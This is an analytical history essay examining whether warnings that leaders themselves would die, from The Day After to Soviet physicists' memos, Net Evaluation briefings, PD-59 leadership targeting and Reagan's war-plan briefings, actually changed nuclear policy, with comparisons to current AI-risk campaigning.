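# Do arguments about personal mortality change how elites approach catastrophic technology risk?

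## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Campaigners against dangerous technologies have long reasoned that leaders would hold a technology back once they saw that it could kill them and their children. The idea dates from the first years of nuclear weapons and has returned with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of its credibility comes from two stories about the 1980s. In one, US President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, and was so shaken that he turned to disarmament. In the other, climate scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the planet, an effect called nuclear winter, and their work frightened both Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Both stories end with cuts in nuclear arsenals, in the film's case usually the treaty on intermediate-range missiles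 that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987.

Many people tell these stories as settled history. Euronews (2023) suggested that influencing Reagan was perhaps the film's greatest achievement. David Craig (2023) wrote in *The Day After*, an article with the same title as the film, that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and nuclear risk, has given prizes based on both stories. Its *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) went to eight people for discovering and publicising nuclear winter, which the institute said had helped to persuade both leaders. Its *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023) honoured the makers of the film, which the institute said had changed Reagan's mind and led him to sign the treaty. The science writer Andy Revkin made a more limited claim to The World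 in 2016, saying that Gorbachev "embraced" nuclear winter while Reagan "talked about it a little bit".

AI campaigners now cite the film as a precedent. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for tighter control of AI, retold the story in March 2026 to introduce a new documentary on the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. Raskin said that they had wanted "a Day After for AI" for years, though Harris acknowledged that the original had been no magic bullet. Harris explained the reasoning behind their hope to Democracy Now! in *The AI Doc* (2026), saying that the race to build AI changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outgrows "the fear of me losing to you". Sean Lawson doubts that frightening Washington works. In *The Day After 2* (2026), he wrote that the warnings of AI companies rehearsing for a catastrophic cyberattack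 replay a script that cyber policy has followed for thirty years without success.

### Three arguments that usually come together

A personal-mortality argument is a claim, made to a decision-maker, that a risk threatens their own life or their family's as well as the public. Here, "elites" means heads of government, ministers, senior officials, legislators and company heads who can change how a country or firm builds or uses a dangerous technology.

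Campaigners rarely argue only that leaders themselves would die. They usually add that millions of others would die and that the nation would lose. A leader can accept both of these added claims and still expect to live, because leaders have shelters, aircraft and warning time that the public lacks. So a leader who gives up a weapon out of pity for the victims, or because a war looks unwinnable, is not responding to the risk of their own death.

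The wording of an argument often obscures whether it appeals to leaders' fear for their own lives or to the national interest. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues wrote that a full-scale nuclear attack "would be suicide for the attacking country", in a passage that a blogger called Sovietologist quoted and disputed in *Did Nuclear Winter End the Arms Race?* (2008). But a country's suicide is a figure of speech, and a president with a deep bunker and a few years of food might survive it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also described countries as if they were people when he told the Carnegie Endowment in 2025 that nations should make clear that superintelligent AI causes them "to fear for their own life". His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, in One Decision's *AI Pioneer* (2023), appealed to China's interest in not having everybody in China killed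 by an AI, whoever built it. That threat includes Chinese officials, but he presented it as a matter of national interest.

Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, came closer to the personal argument when he accepted the Future of Life Institute prize and said he had made the film partly out of "simple selfishness", as a father. Similarly, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* reports that Harris mentions friends working on AI risk in the new documentary who think "their kids won't see high school". Because those are the researchers' children, a legislator in the audience still has to connect the risk to their own.

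Campaigners have a reason to make the danger personal. Soares told the Carnegie Endowment that he often meets people who say that maybe humanity should die, but that none of them says it of a little sister or a child. The idea that people take a danger more seriously when it is personal is a plausible guess about psychology. Testing it on leaders would mean finding cases where the danger to the leader changed while the danger to the public stayed the same, and seeing whether the leader's conduct changed too.

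### Four questions to ask of every case

1. Did the leader meet the argument?
2. Did the leader take it personally?
3. Did the leader's beliefs change?
4. Did policy change in a way that would not otherwise have happened?

A screening or a briefing is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. A leader may have seen a depiction of strangers dying in Kansas without anyone saying "this would happen to you".

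The hardest thing to establish is whether the leader took the message personally. Psychologists use the term self-relevance for how much a message concerns the hearer's own life and interests. A leader's remark about their own family, house or chances of survival would be evidence of it. Low spirits alone are not enough, because they may have another cause. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed", which fits grief for other people at least as well as fear for himself.

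To show that a leader's belief changed, we need evidence of what the leader believed before. If a leader already thought that nobody could win a nuclear war and still thought so after watching a film about it, the film did not change that belief, although it may have made it more vivid or more urgent.

Popular accounts tend to jump from the first question to the last. Just Security states that the film "had real political consequences" because Reagan watched it and went on to negotiate arms treaties, but that sequence doesn't show that the film caused the treaties. Robock and colleagues did somewhat better by pointing out that warhead numbers began to fall steeply five years before the Soviet Union ended, so its collapse cannot have started the fall. This rules out one rival explanation but not the others. Sovietologist asked why this warning should have worked when scientists had been calling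 nuclear war a terrible idea since the 1940s, which is a fair question about any account in which one message changes a leader's mind.

Policy can change without leaders fearing for their own lives. The Arms Control Association credits *The Day After* with adding momentum to the public movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons. If that movement then influenced the White House, the film changed policy through voters, and the president feared losing support. Belief can also fail to change policy. In *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, a fable about an imaginary country that faces a dangerous technology, the narrator asks whether the country's political system responded effectively and answers, "No. Of course not."

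### What a frightened leader might do

Leaders who fear for their lives all want to survive, but they can respond in at least four ways. They can choose restraint, meaning a policy that lowers the danger for everyone, such as a treaty, a halt or a cut in arsenals. They can seek private protection, such as a bunker or an evacuation plan, which lowers the danger only for themselves. They can build more weapons or strike at the source of the threat. And some will decide that the threat is not real.

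Fear of death could lead a leader to build a shelter rather than try to prevent a catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. A leader's risk of dying in a catastrophe is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that the leader dies if it does. Suppose war has a 10% chance of breaking out over some period, and a 90% chance of killing the leader if it does. The leader's risk is then 9%. A treaty that halves the chance of war lowers that risk to 4.5%. A shelter that cuts the leader's chance of dying in a war from 90% to 20% lowers it to 2%, but does nothing for anyone outside. A purely selfish leader would choose the shelter. The treaty would then be worth less to that leader, because halving the chance of war would lower the risk by one percentage point instead of 4.5.

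Yudkowsky and Soares in effect deny that leaders can lower their own chance of dying if the catastrophe happens. If a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, no bunker helps, and a leader can only make the event less likely. This is a real difference from nuclear war, but it changes a leader's behaviour only if the leader believes it. The argument also leaves open what would make the event less likely.

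Equally frightened people disagree about how to stay safe. A leader who thinks that strength prevents war will buy weapons to stay alive. In his diary entry on the film, reprinted by Gizmodo, Reagan wrote that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that "there is never a nuclear war". Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment observed that Elon Musk was among the first prominent people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity and then founded an AI company, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had to build AI because he did not trust Google with it. Yudkowsky's proposal for restraining AI also relies on force. He told One Decision that the great powers should put all AI chips under joint supervision and destroy any rogue data centre with a conventional strike, even if its owner made nuclear threats.

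People can deny a risk sincerely, because they tend to judge evidence more harshly when it threatens them. Psychologists call this defensive processing, and it means that making a warning more personal may make it less believable. Researchers have mostly studied it using fear appeals, which are messages that describe a harm and recommend an action to avoid it, on subjects such as smoking and disease.

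An effect on policy can therefore go in either direction. The same briefing might push one leader towards a treaty and another towards a larger arsenal, and averaging the two would show no effect even though the briefing influenced both leaders. So a leader's visible distress is poor evidence of what that leader will do next.

### Which records deserve most weight

The best evidence is what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out, especially in diaries and minutes. But some diarists write for posterity, and note-takers tidy up what was said. Few presidents tell a meeting of officials that they are afraid to die, so minutes that don't mention this fear are only weak evidence that a leader didn't feel it.

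Staff memoranda rank next. They show what advisers gave a leader and when, though not whether the leader read it. They are especially useful as evidence about policy, because a leader who has changed course usually has to ask somebody for options. Intelligence estimates rank below memoranda because, while they are good evidence of what one government believed about another, their writers had only secondhand evidence of what a foreign leader thought and felt.

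Memoirs are weaker evidence still, for two reasons. Hindsight can distort them, because someone who knows that a treaty was eventually reached remembers the moments that seem to lead to it and forgets the ones that led nowhere. Self-interest can also distort them, perhaps unconsciously, because a former leader would rather credit a change of heart than budget pressure or a rival's concessions. Memoirs are still worth considering, since nobody else can testify to the author's private fear, but they need support from earlier sources.

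The recollections of film-makers and scientists rank last as evidence of a leader's motives, because most of them were not present when the leader made decisions and the story makes their work look important. Robock and colleagues, for example, traced the end of the arms race to a debate that their own field had started. They had a stake in that conclusion, although they claimed less than Sovietologist suggested when it mocked them for believing that they had "single-handedly ended the arms race".

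Comparing later accounts with Reagan's diary entry also shows how the story has changed. When Raskin quoted the entry on the Center for Humane Technology podcast, his version omitted the deterrent and kept only the resolve to do all we can to see that there is never a nuclear war. In an interview with the writer Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post, Tristan Harris said Reagan was depressed "for several weeks" and, with some hesitation, placed the viewing in the White House. Craig places it at Camp David. These changes may not be deliberate. Each makes the film's effect slightly clearer or the scene slightly simpler, as usually happens when people retell stories for a purpose.

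### An invented case

Suppose a prime minister watches a television drama in which an engineered virus kills most of a capital city, including the cabinet. Four years later she signs a treaty that closes the laboratories able to make such a virus, and in her memoirs she writes that the drama changed her life. But between the drama and the treaty, a rival country elected a friendlier government and one of her own country's laboratories had an accident.

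A historian who wanted to credit the film would look first at the months before she saw it. Cabinet minutes from January in which she rejects the treaty would be good evidence. So would a diary entry from the night she saw it that mentions her son, a note the following week asking the health ministry for options, and a draft from that review whose wording survives into the treaty. The strongest evidence would be that she overruled her defence minister before the accident and before the rival's election, because neither could then have been the reason.

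Other papers would point to coincidence. They might show that she had asked for a treaty text the previous November. They might also show that she gave the film one line in her diary, and that her negotiators' instructions stayed the same for two years and changed three weeks after the rival's election. The film would look even less necessary if a neighbouring prime minister who never saw it signed on the same day.

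The historian might also find an invoice, dated that April, for sealed ventilation at her official residence. In that case, she took the film personally but responded within weeks by protecting herself, so the treaty would need another explanation.

Records of this kind occasionally turn up, and one concerns Reagan and another 1983 film, *WarGames*. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes its nuclear war program for a game and nearly starts a war. According to Common Dreams, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could really happen. After a review, he was told that the problem was "much worse than you think", and fifteen months later the government issued a directive on computer security. The Future of Life Institute puts the gap at eighteen months. These events connect the film to policy far more clearly than a viewing and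 a treaty four years apart. But Reagan had asked whether the computers were safe, and nothing in the story suggests that he was thinking of his own death.

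## 1945 to 1980: Leaders learn that nuclear war would kill them too

In 1945 an American president could order an atomic attack with little risk to his own life, because no other country had the bomb until 1949. The hydrogen bomb ended that safety, and by the mid-1950s a single aircraft could destroy a capital city and the government in it. By then, scientists and staff officers on both sides had begun to explain this to their leaders. Later accounts describe several of those leaders as horrified, though the sources for their reactions vary greatly in quality. Nuclear arsenals grew under all of these leaders.

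### Malenkov and the physicists' warning

Georgy Malenkov became Soviet premier when Stalin died in 1953. In an election speech on 12 March 1954, he said that a war between the Soviet Union and the United States with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". TIME's *The Cold War*, published within days of the speech, said this was news to the Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy only capitalism.

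His most likely source was a warning by four senior physicists in the Soviet bomb project, including its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov. The physicist Yuri Smirnov and the historian Vladislav Zubok described the warning in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), using a copy from the Communist Party archives. The four physicists wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible everywhere on Earth and that defence against such weapons was practically impossible. They called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. Their forecast plainly applied to Soviet leaders too, but they wrote about "mankind" and made no special appeal to the men who would read it.

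The dates don't quite fit, because the physicists mentioned two American hydrogen bomb tests, and the second took place on 27 March, two weeks after Malenkov spoke. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the project, sent the text to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, on 1 April. Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told Malenkov the substance earlier, but they cite no document showing this. Malenkov may simply have followed the news, since reports broke the day before his speech that the first test had forced unplanned evacuations in the Pacific.

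Malenkov reversed his position in April. Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were competing with him for power, and after they criticised him at a Central Committee meeting, he said publicly that an atomic attack by the West would lead to the collapse of capitalism. One or both of them presumably also stopped the physicists' article from appearing. At another meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev called Malenkov's original remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if all must perish, and said it would then be better to hand out coffins now. Malenkov lost the premiership the following month, at a session of the Soviet parliament that also raised declared defence spending.

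Molotov's reply looks like defensive processing, since he attacked the forecast for its consequences and didn't dispute the physicists' arithmetic. It was also a convenient way to bring down a rival, and we can't tell from the transcript how much of it he believed. Alarm also didn't stop the physicists' allies from working on weapons. Malyshev said he had helped to write the warning, but four months earlier he had written to the party leadership about creating a long-range missile with a nuclear warhead (Malyshev 1953, *Memorandum by V. A. Malyshev, et. al., to the Presidium*).

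### Khrushchev's sleepless nights

Khrushchev soon adopted the view he had condemned, and he may have held it all along. Mohamed Heikal, an Egyptian editor who knew him, reported in a 1978 book that Khrushchev couldn't sleep for several days after he became party leader in September 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons. He slept again once he had convinced himself that nobody could ever use them. Heikal published the story 25 years after the briefing and seven years after Khrushchev's death, so it is weak evidence. If the story is accurate, Khrushchev had lost sleep over nuclear weapons about sixteen months before he attacked Malenkov for saying in public how bad a nuclear war would be. It is also unclear whether he was afraid of his own death or everyone else's.

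Khrushchev's later record was mixed. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, told President Dwight Eisenhower that he personally favoured abolishing atomic and hydrogen weapons. Smirnov and Zubok have no doubt that Khrushchev had approved the remark. In 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. In March 1958 Khrushchev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans, and Smirnov and Zubok think the physicists may have influenced him. By then, however, Kurchatov was promoting an argument about harm to strangers. At his suggestion, the physicist Andrei Sakharov had studied fallout and estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might claim nearly 10,000 victims over several thousand years, which made the risk to any one leader very small.

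The halt in testing did not last. On 6 September 1961, Khrushchev told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that new tests were a necessary response to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). Eight weeks later, a Soviet bomber dropped a 50-megaton bomb over the Arctic, causing the largest human-made explosion ever.

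Khrushchev probably came closest to feeling the danger himself in October 1962, after the United States discovered his missiles in Cuba. Fyodor Burlatsky, who had worked for the Central Committee, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Fyoder Burlatsky, 1987* (1987) that Khrushchev "really began to feel the threat" of nuclear attack on both countries. According to Burlatsky, he wrote a long message to President John F. Kennedy to make him feel it too. If so, Khrushchev was using something close to a personal-mortality argument on Kennedy. He withdrew the missiles soon afterwards, in return for a promise not to attack Cuba and a secret understanding about American missiles in Turkey.

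Burlatsky also remembered that as he left the office on 27 October with a colleague, the colleague asked whether he had sent his family to the country in case the Americans attacked. That official did take the danger personally, and he thought first of moving his family. But Burlatsky was speaking 25 years later, and his memory or information was not always good. In the same interview he said no Soviet warheads had reached Cuba, but Soviet officers later revealed that they had.

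According to Burlatsky, the crisis convinced Khrushchev that nobody could use nuclear weapons and that the arms race had to stop. In 1963 his government signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but it also built more missiles. In the 1970s the US Defense Department commissioned three scholars to write a history of the arms race. They concluded that the retreat from Cuba set off a two-year debate in Moscow, which ended with a decision to deploy many more intercontinental missiles. The historian William Burr, who summarised their work for the Wilson Center, warned that they had no access to Soviet archives and relied on inference. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a government frightened by one crisis may want both to have fewer crises and to be in a stronger position in the next one.

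### The Net Evaluation briefings

American presidents received regular warnings about nuclear war. From the mid-1950s, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret body of the National Security Council, estimated each year what a war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, described the subcommittee's reports in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014). Earlier studies, under President Harry Truman, had mainly estimated the damage American bombers would do and had not covered a Soviet attack on the United States.

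Some of the attacks described in the new scenarios would have killed the people being briefed on them. The 1957 scenario began with smuggled nuclear devices exploding in New York and Washington. In the 1958 scenario, 553 Soviet weapons killed 50 million of 179 million Americans, and the American retaliation killed 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within a month.

Eisenhower heard the 1958 report on 20 November. His reaction is the best documented of the period because an official wrote up the discussion the same day. Discussing how much damage the United States should plan to inflict, he said there was "obviously a limit — a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. He thought the attack in the report was about right because it would paralyse the Soviet Union, and he saw no need for "100 per cent pulverization".

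Eisenhower then asked for a study of which targets would best deter a Soviet attack. The staff recommended a mix of military sites and cities, with casualties above 35 per cent in the Soviet Union and 15 per cent in China. Planners used this recommendation to draw up the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the comprehensive American plan for nuclear war, which Eisenhower approved in late 1960. The remark about human limits had led to this plan within about two years. The scale of the planned destruction troubled some of the president's advisers. Planners aimed for at least a 90 per cent chance of achieving the intended damage to a target, which his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, considered excessive.

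Kennedy had his first briefing on 20 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The analysts estimated that a Soviet surprise attack would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans and shatter the framework of the federal government. His Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, wrote in a 1990 memoir that Kennedy turned to him after a briefing and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." The National Security Archive suggests that Rusk may have been describing the July 1961 briefing, but the date is uncertain and he was writing almost three decades later.

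The only known record from the time is a short memorandum for Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who missed the meeting. The American Prospect (1994) published it as evidence that American officers were planning a first strike. The National Security Archive rejects that reading because the subcommittee was analysing a Soviet attack and had no part in writing war plans. Rusk's anecdote, if it belongs here, shows disgust at what people are prepared to do to each other rather than fear for oneself.

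Five days after the briefing, Kennedy asked Congress for more than $3 billion in extra military spending and for money to prepare public fallout shelters. The Berlin crisis is enough to explain this request without the briefing. There is clearer evidence of a change of belief in September 1963. Analysts had found the previous year that the balance after a war would favour the United States, but they now reported that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States fired first. According to the record of the meeting, Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that striking first no longer offered an advantage.

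Even so, the American war plan kept an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack. That briefing also cannot explain the test ban treaty, Kennedy's best-known act of restraint, because Rusk had signed it five weeks earlier.

### Brezhnev's exercise

Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, was reportedly frightened by a military exercise in 1972. General Andrian Danilevich, a strategist on the Soviet General Staff, described it to American interviewers in the early 1990s. The staff first showed the party leaders that an American first strike would kill some 80 million people and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their strength. Then they asked Brezhnev to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. By Danilevich's account, Brezhnev went pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether it was really only an exercise.

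Danilevich gave his account about twenty years after the event, and no minutes have surfaced to confirm it. The details seem plausible, but a man who keeps asking whether a launch is real may be afraid of starting a war by mistake rather than of dying himself.

Brezhnev signed the first agreement limiting strategic arms in May 1972, but the talks had begun in 1969, long before the exercise. Zubok wrote in Boston Review that Brezhnev negotiated because Soviet leaders understood the dangers and costs of the build-up. They kept building anyway, because they saw matching the Americans as the way to stay alive. Zubok traces this to the German invasion of 1941, which left that generation determined never again to be caught unprepared or with weaker forces.

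### Why a shelter weakens the case for restraint

Leaders on both sides also had bunkers, which weaken a selfish leader's reason to prevent a war, as the earlier example of the treaty and the shelter showed. Suppose that restraint would cut a leader's yearly chance of dying in a nuclear war from 2% to 1%. For a leader with a shelter that removes 80% of the risk, restraint would cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.2%, a gain of only 0.2 percentage points instead of one. Over ten years in office, restraint would cut an unsheltered leader's risk from about 18% to about 10%, and a sheltered leader's from about 4% to about 2%.

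This leaves out much of what a leader might care about. Burlatsky's colleague was thinking of his family, and a shelter may have no room for them, or they may not reach it in time. If the leader has one child outside and values that child's life equally, restraint is worth 1.2 points instead of 0.2. If surviving in a ruined country seems only half as good as ordinary life, the value of restraint for a sheltered leader rises from 0.2 points to the equivalent of 0.6. A leader may also love the country for its own sake, or dread ruling what is left of it.

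The example also assumes that restraint has no drawbacks and is certain to work, but in practice its results depend on the rival. And it assumes the shelter doesn't change the chance of war, though a leader who feels safe may take more risks in a crisis.

### Threatening the leaders themselves

American strategists reasoned that if Soviet leaders expected to survive in their bunkers, a threat to Soviet cities might not deter them, but a threat to the bunkers might. Strategists call aiming weapons at the other side's leaders, their offices and their shelters "leadership targeting". Its best-known statement is Presidential Directive 59, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 25 July 1980.

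The targets were not new. The 1957 scenario already had American bombers and missiles striking 74 Soviet government control centres. *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (Brown, 1978), a review of the war plans by Carter's defence secretary, listed destroying the Soviet national leadership as one of the plans' four existing aims. The review acknowledged uncertainty about what deterred the Soviets and expressed doubt that threatening population and industry worked best.

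Other officials disagreed. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes a meeting on 4 April 1979 at which national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance both said that Soviet leaders most feared the threat to their population. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, thought otherwise. If Brzezinski and Vance were right, Soviet leaders cared a good deal about people outside the bunkers, and the arithmetic, which assumes a selfish leader, describes them poorly.

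In May 1980, the staff members Odom and Welch sent Brzezinski the final draft of the directive (*Nuclear Employment PD*, 1980). Its stated purpose was to ensure that no adversary could regard any likely outcome of a war as a victory. Planners were to give priority to military forces and command posts as targets. They were also to prepare separate attacks on the Soviet "political control system", so that a president could order those attacks at once or hold them back for a long time.

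The draft does not mention anyone's fear of death. Brown came closer in his last annual report to Congress, in January 1981, where he argued that Soviet leaders highly valued their regime's survival, so an American ability to destroy it would help deter them. This was in effect a personal-mortality argument addressed to the Politburo, though he put it in terms of Soviet power.

Worry about the American leadership's survival had helped produce the directive. In the spring of 1977, Carter questioned Brown about survivability and the conduct of a limited nuclear war. Brzezinski reminded Carter of this later that year in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. A staff account published by the National Security Archive traces the interest in more flexible targeting at least partly to a review of White House emergency procedures that spring. Two years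 later, Brown told colleagues that the American leadership was "substantially more vulnerable" than the Soviet one.

In June 1980, a month before the targeting directive, Carter signed a directive on continuity of government, the plans for keeping a chain of command working through a nuclear attack. Brzezinski (1980), in *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, warned him that until the new system was ready, the country might be unable to ride out a well-planned attack and pass authority to a third or fourth successor. President Ronald Reagan later took this work further. Such plans protect leaders, but they also help deter attack, because an enemy who cannot destroy the chain of command has less reason to attack it.

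### Who would end the war?

Newspapers revealed the directive within two weeks. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left "to turn off the war" if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centres. The drafters had seen this problem and wanted to be able to negotiate an end to the fighting, which is one reason to hold back attacks on political targets. Brown conceded in his 1981 report that killing the Soviet high command would often be unwise.

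But according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979), Brown thought that a successful attack on the Soviet leadership would have to come very early in a war. A president who waited, in order to keep someone to negotiate with, would give the leaders time to disappear. Brown told officials at the meeting, on 26 April 1979, that the United States knew of some Soviet bunkers but could not be sure it knew of them all. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, asked whether it would be wise to destroy Moscow's ability to hold its forces back. He suggested that if the top leaders vanished, strikes by the remaining Soviet forces might become automatic.

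Critics also feared that the policy would encourage the Soviets to fire first. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that emphasis on leadership targets could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability". A leader who expects missiles to reach his office within minutes has a reason to launch on the first warning, which may be false. The Americans were also tempted to launch on warning. At Brown's insistence the directive included an option to do so, which Odom and Welch considered "operationally a very dangerous thing".

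Soviet commanders may already have been frightened enough without the extra threat. The directive reflected a belief that they thought they could win a nuclear war. But post-Cold War research summarised by the National Security Archive suggests that they had no working definition of victory and little confidence that their country would survive. Brown himself put little faith in scenarios of controlled nuclear war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008) quotes his warning, written after he left office, that the first half-hour of a nuclear war could kill over 100 million Americans, as many Soviet citizens and as many Europeans.

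### Bunkers and Perimeter

The Soviet Union kept protecting its leaders and its ability to retaliate, though much of that effort predated the directive. At the April 1979 meeting, the intelligence officer Howard Stoertz said that analysts were continually discovering new aspects of Soviet leadership protection, but that most of the facilities had existed for some time. In 1988 the Pentagon described a forty-year programme of shelters, some of them hundreds of metres underground, with room for thousands of officials. Leadership targeting therefore cannot have prompted the programme, though it may have given the Soviets a reason to continue it.

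The earlier arithmetic suggests why digging was attractive. Suppose that accurate American warheads halved the shelter's protection, so that it removed only 40% of the leader's risk. The leader's yearly chance of death would rise from 0.4% to 1.2%. Restraint would then reduce that chance by 0.6 percentage points, three times as much as before, and to that extent the threat would work as intended. But restoring the old protection with a deeper bunker would reduce it by 0.8 points, and the leader could build the bunker without anyone else's agreement. On these invented numbers, a purely selfish leader who had to choose would still dig.

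Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to protect the ability to retaliate. They began work in the mid-1970s, again before the directive, and the system entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, the power to retaliate passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, brought the system to public attention in 1993.

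People still had to act for Perimeter to retaliate, so it was not quite the automatic response that Aaron had feared. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, later argued that it made the world safer because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the attack proved real. But for a leader concerned only with his own life, Perimeter was of little use unless it deterred an American attack, and the Soviet government kept it secret from the Americans.

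## 1981 to 1983: Reagan's war-plan briefings and The Day After

When Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, he inherited Carter's war plans, along with procedures for keeping a president alive long enough to carry them out. Over the next three years, a gunman nearly killed him, officers briefed him on how a nuclear war would unfold, he looked in on an exercise in which a simulated Soviet attack killed the president, played by a stand-in, and he watched *The Day After*. He kept a diary throughout, so we can compare what he wrote at the time with what others said later.

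### The shooting

On 30 March 1981, John Hinckley shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel, and the bullet stopped about an inch from his heart. When Reagan was well enough to resume his diary, he wrote that whatever happened now, he owed his life to God and would try to serve him in every way he could. He didn't mention nuclear weapons in that vow, but in his 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, he wondered whether coming so close to death had made him feel that he should use his remaining years to reduce the threat of nuclear war.

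If Reagan remembered his feelings correctly, this is the best evidence that the thought of his own death influenced his nuclear policy. But he wrote the memoir after the treaties, when he had good reason to see a purpose in his survival, and his actions in 1981 are mixed evidence. In April, while still recovering, he wrote to Brezhnev by hand, hoping to start a dialogue, but in October he announced a large programme of new bombers and missiles. Nobody had tried to persuade him that a nuclear war would kill him. The shooting may have given him a sense of mission, but he had already disliked nuclear weapons for years.

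### The 1982 war-plan briefing

The shooting may also have delayed Reagan's full briefing on the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US nuclear war plan, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, which draws on declassified papers. Richard Nixon had received his within days of taking office, but Reagan waited thirteen months. He did get a hurried introduction in November 1981, when he flew in the airborne command post on the 15th, heard more about the briefcase containing the attack options on the 16th, and ran through a simulated missile attack at the Pentagon on the 17th.

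On the 18th, he made his first big disarmament proposal. Under this "zero option", the United States would cancel the missiles it planned to put in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Granieri's *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* shows that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had argued for a zero proposal at a National Security Council meeting on 13 October, a month before the flight. The timing of Reagan's proposal is therefore not enough to show that three days of briefings frightened him into restraint.

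The full briefing took place in the White House Situation Room on 26 February 1982. Thomas Reed, the aide who organised it, had written that Reagan needed it "for the safety of the country as well as his own". According to his outline, a massive Soviet attack could kill up to 80 million Americans without civil defence. The outline also listed the government's relocation sites outside Washington, which Soviet planners were likely to target and which included some of the president's own emergency locations. A president would have about 25 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory and only a few minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. Reed recalled that at a second session the next day, the briefers explained "how we would protect him personally".

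Reagan's staff did talk to him about his own survival, but as a matter of procedure. None of the papers shows anyone citing the danger to him as a reason to avoid war or give up weapons. But if he understood the point about the relocation sites, he had less reason to count on a shelter than the selfish leader in the earlier calculation.

The National Security Archive concludes that Reagan's reaction to the briefing "remains unknown", though it thinks the briefing may have strengthened his dislike of nuclear weapons. Reed remembered him asking questions and trying to understand the "incredible consequences" of a nuclear exchange, but Reed published that in a memoir 22 years later. Even if Reagan had come away wanting to fight a smaller war, he could not have done so. The outline listed an option to spare cities, but given the military planners' definition of "city", a strike ordered under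 that option would have destroyed the cities anyway.

### A mock president dies

The briefing prepared Reagan for Ivy League, a nuclear command exercise that ran from 1 to 5 March 1982. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), played the vice president. The scenario is still secret, but the *Wall Street Journal* obtained an outline within weeks. In it, fighting spread from Korea, south-west Asia and Europe, the Soviets used chemical weapons, and Rogers replied with tactical nuclear weapons. On the fourth day, a 5,000-megaton Soviet attack killed the president in the White House. Helms, aboard the airborne command post, then ordered an attack on the Soviet Union drawn from the American war plan. According to one unsourced account, the players applauded.

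Reagan visited the players on the first day. According to Reed, Reagan saw a preview of the attack in which much of the country turned into "a sea of red". His diary for that day mentions only work on speeches for a trip. On the last day, he telephoned the players from his ranch and said he prayed that the country would never need what they had rehearsed.

The clearest policy to follow this direct demonstration that nuclear war could kill a president was a plan for replacing one. In September 1982, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 55, "Enduring Government Leadership", which provided for hiding possible successors around the country during a crisis. Because the plan mattered most if Reagan was dead, it was not quite private protection. Officials also valued it as a deterrent. An exercise held alongside Ivy League gave some idea of how well the plan might work. Richard Schweiker,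 the health secretary, played one of the hidden successors, and a CIA observer noted that Schweiker had trouble understanding the briefing on the war plan.

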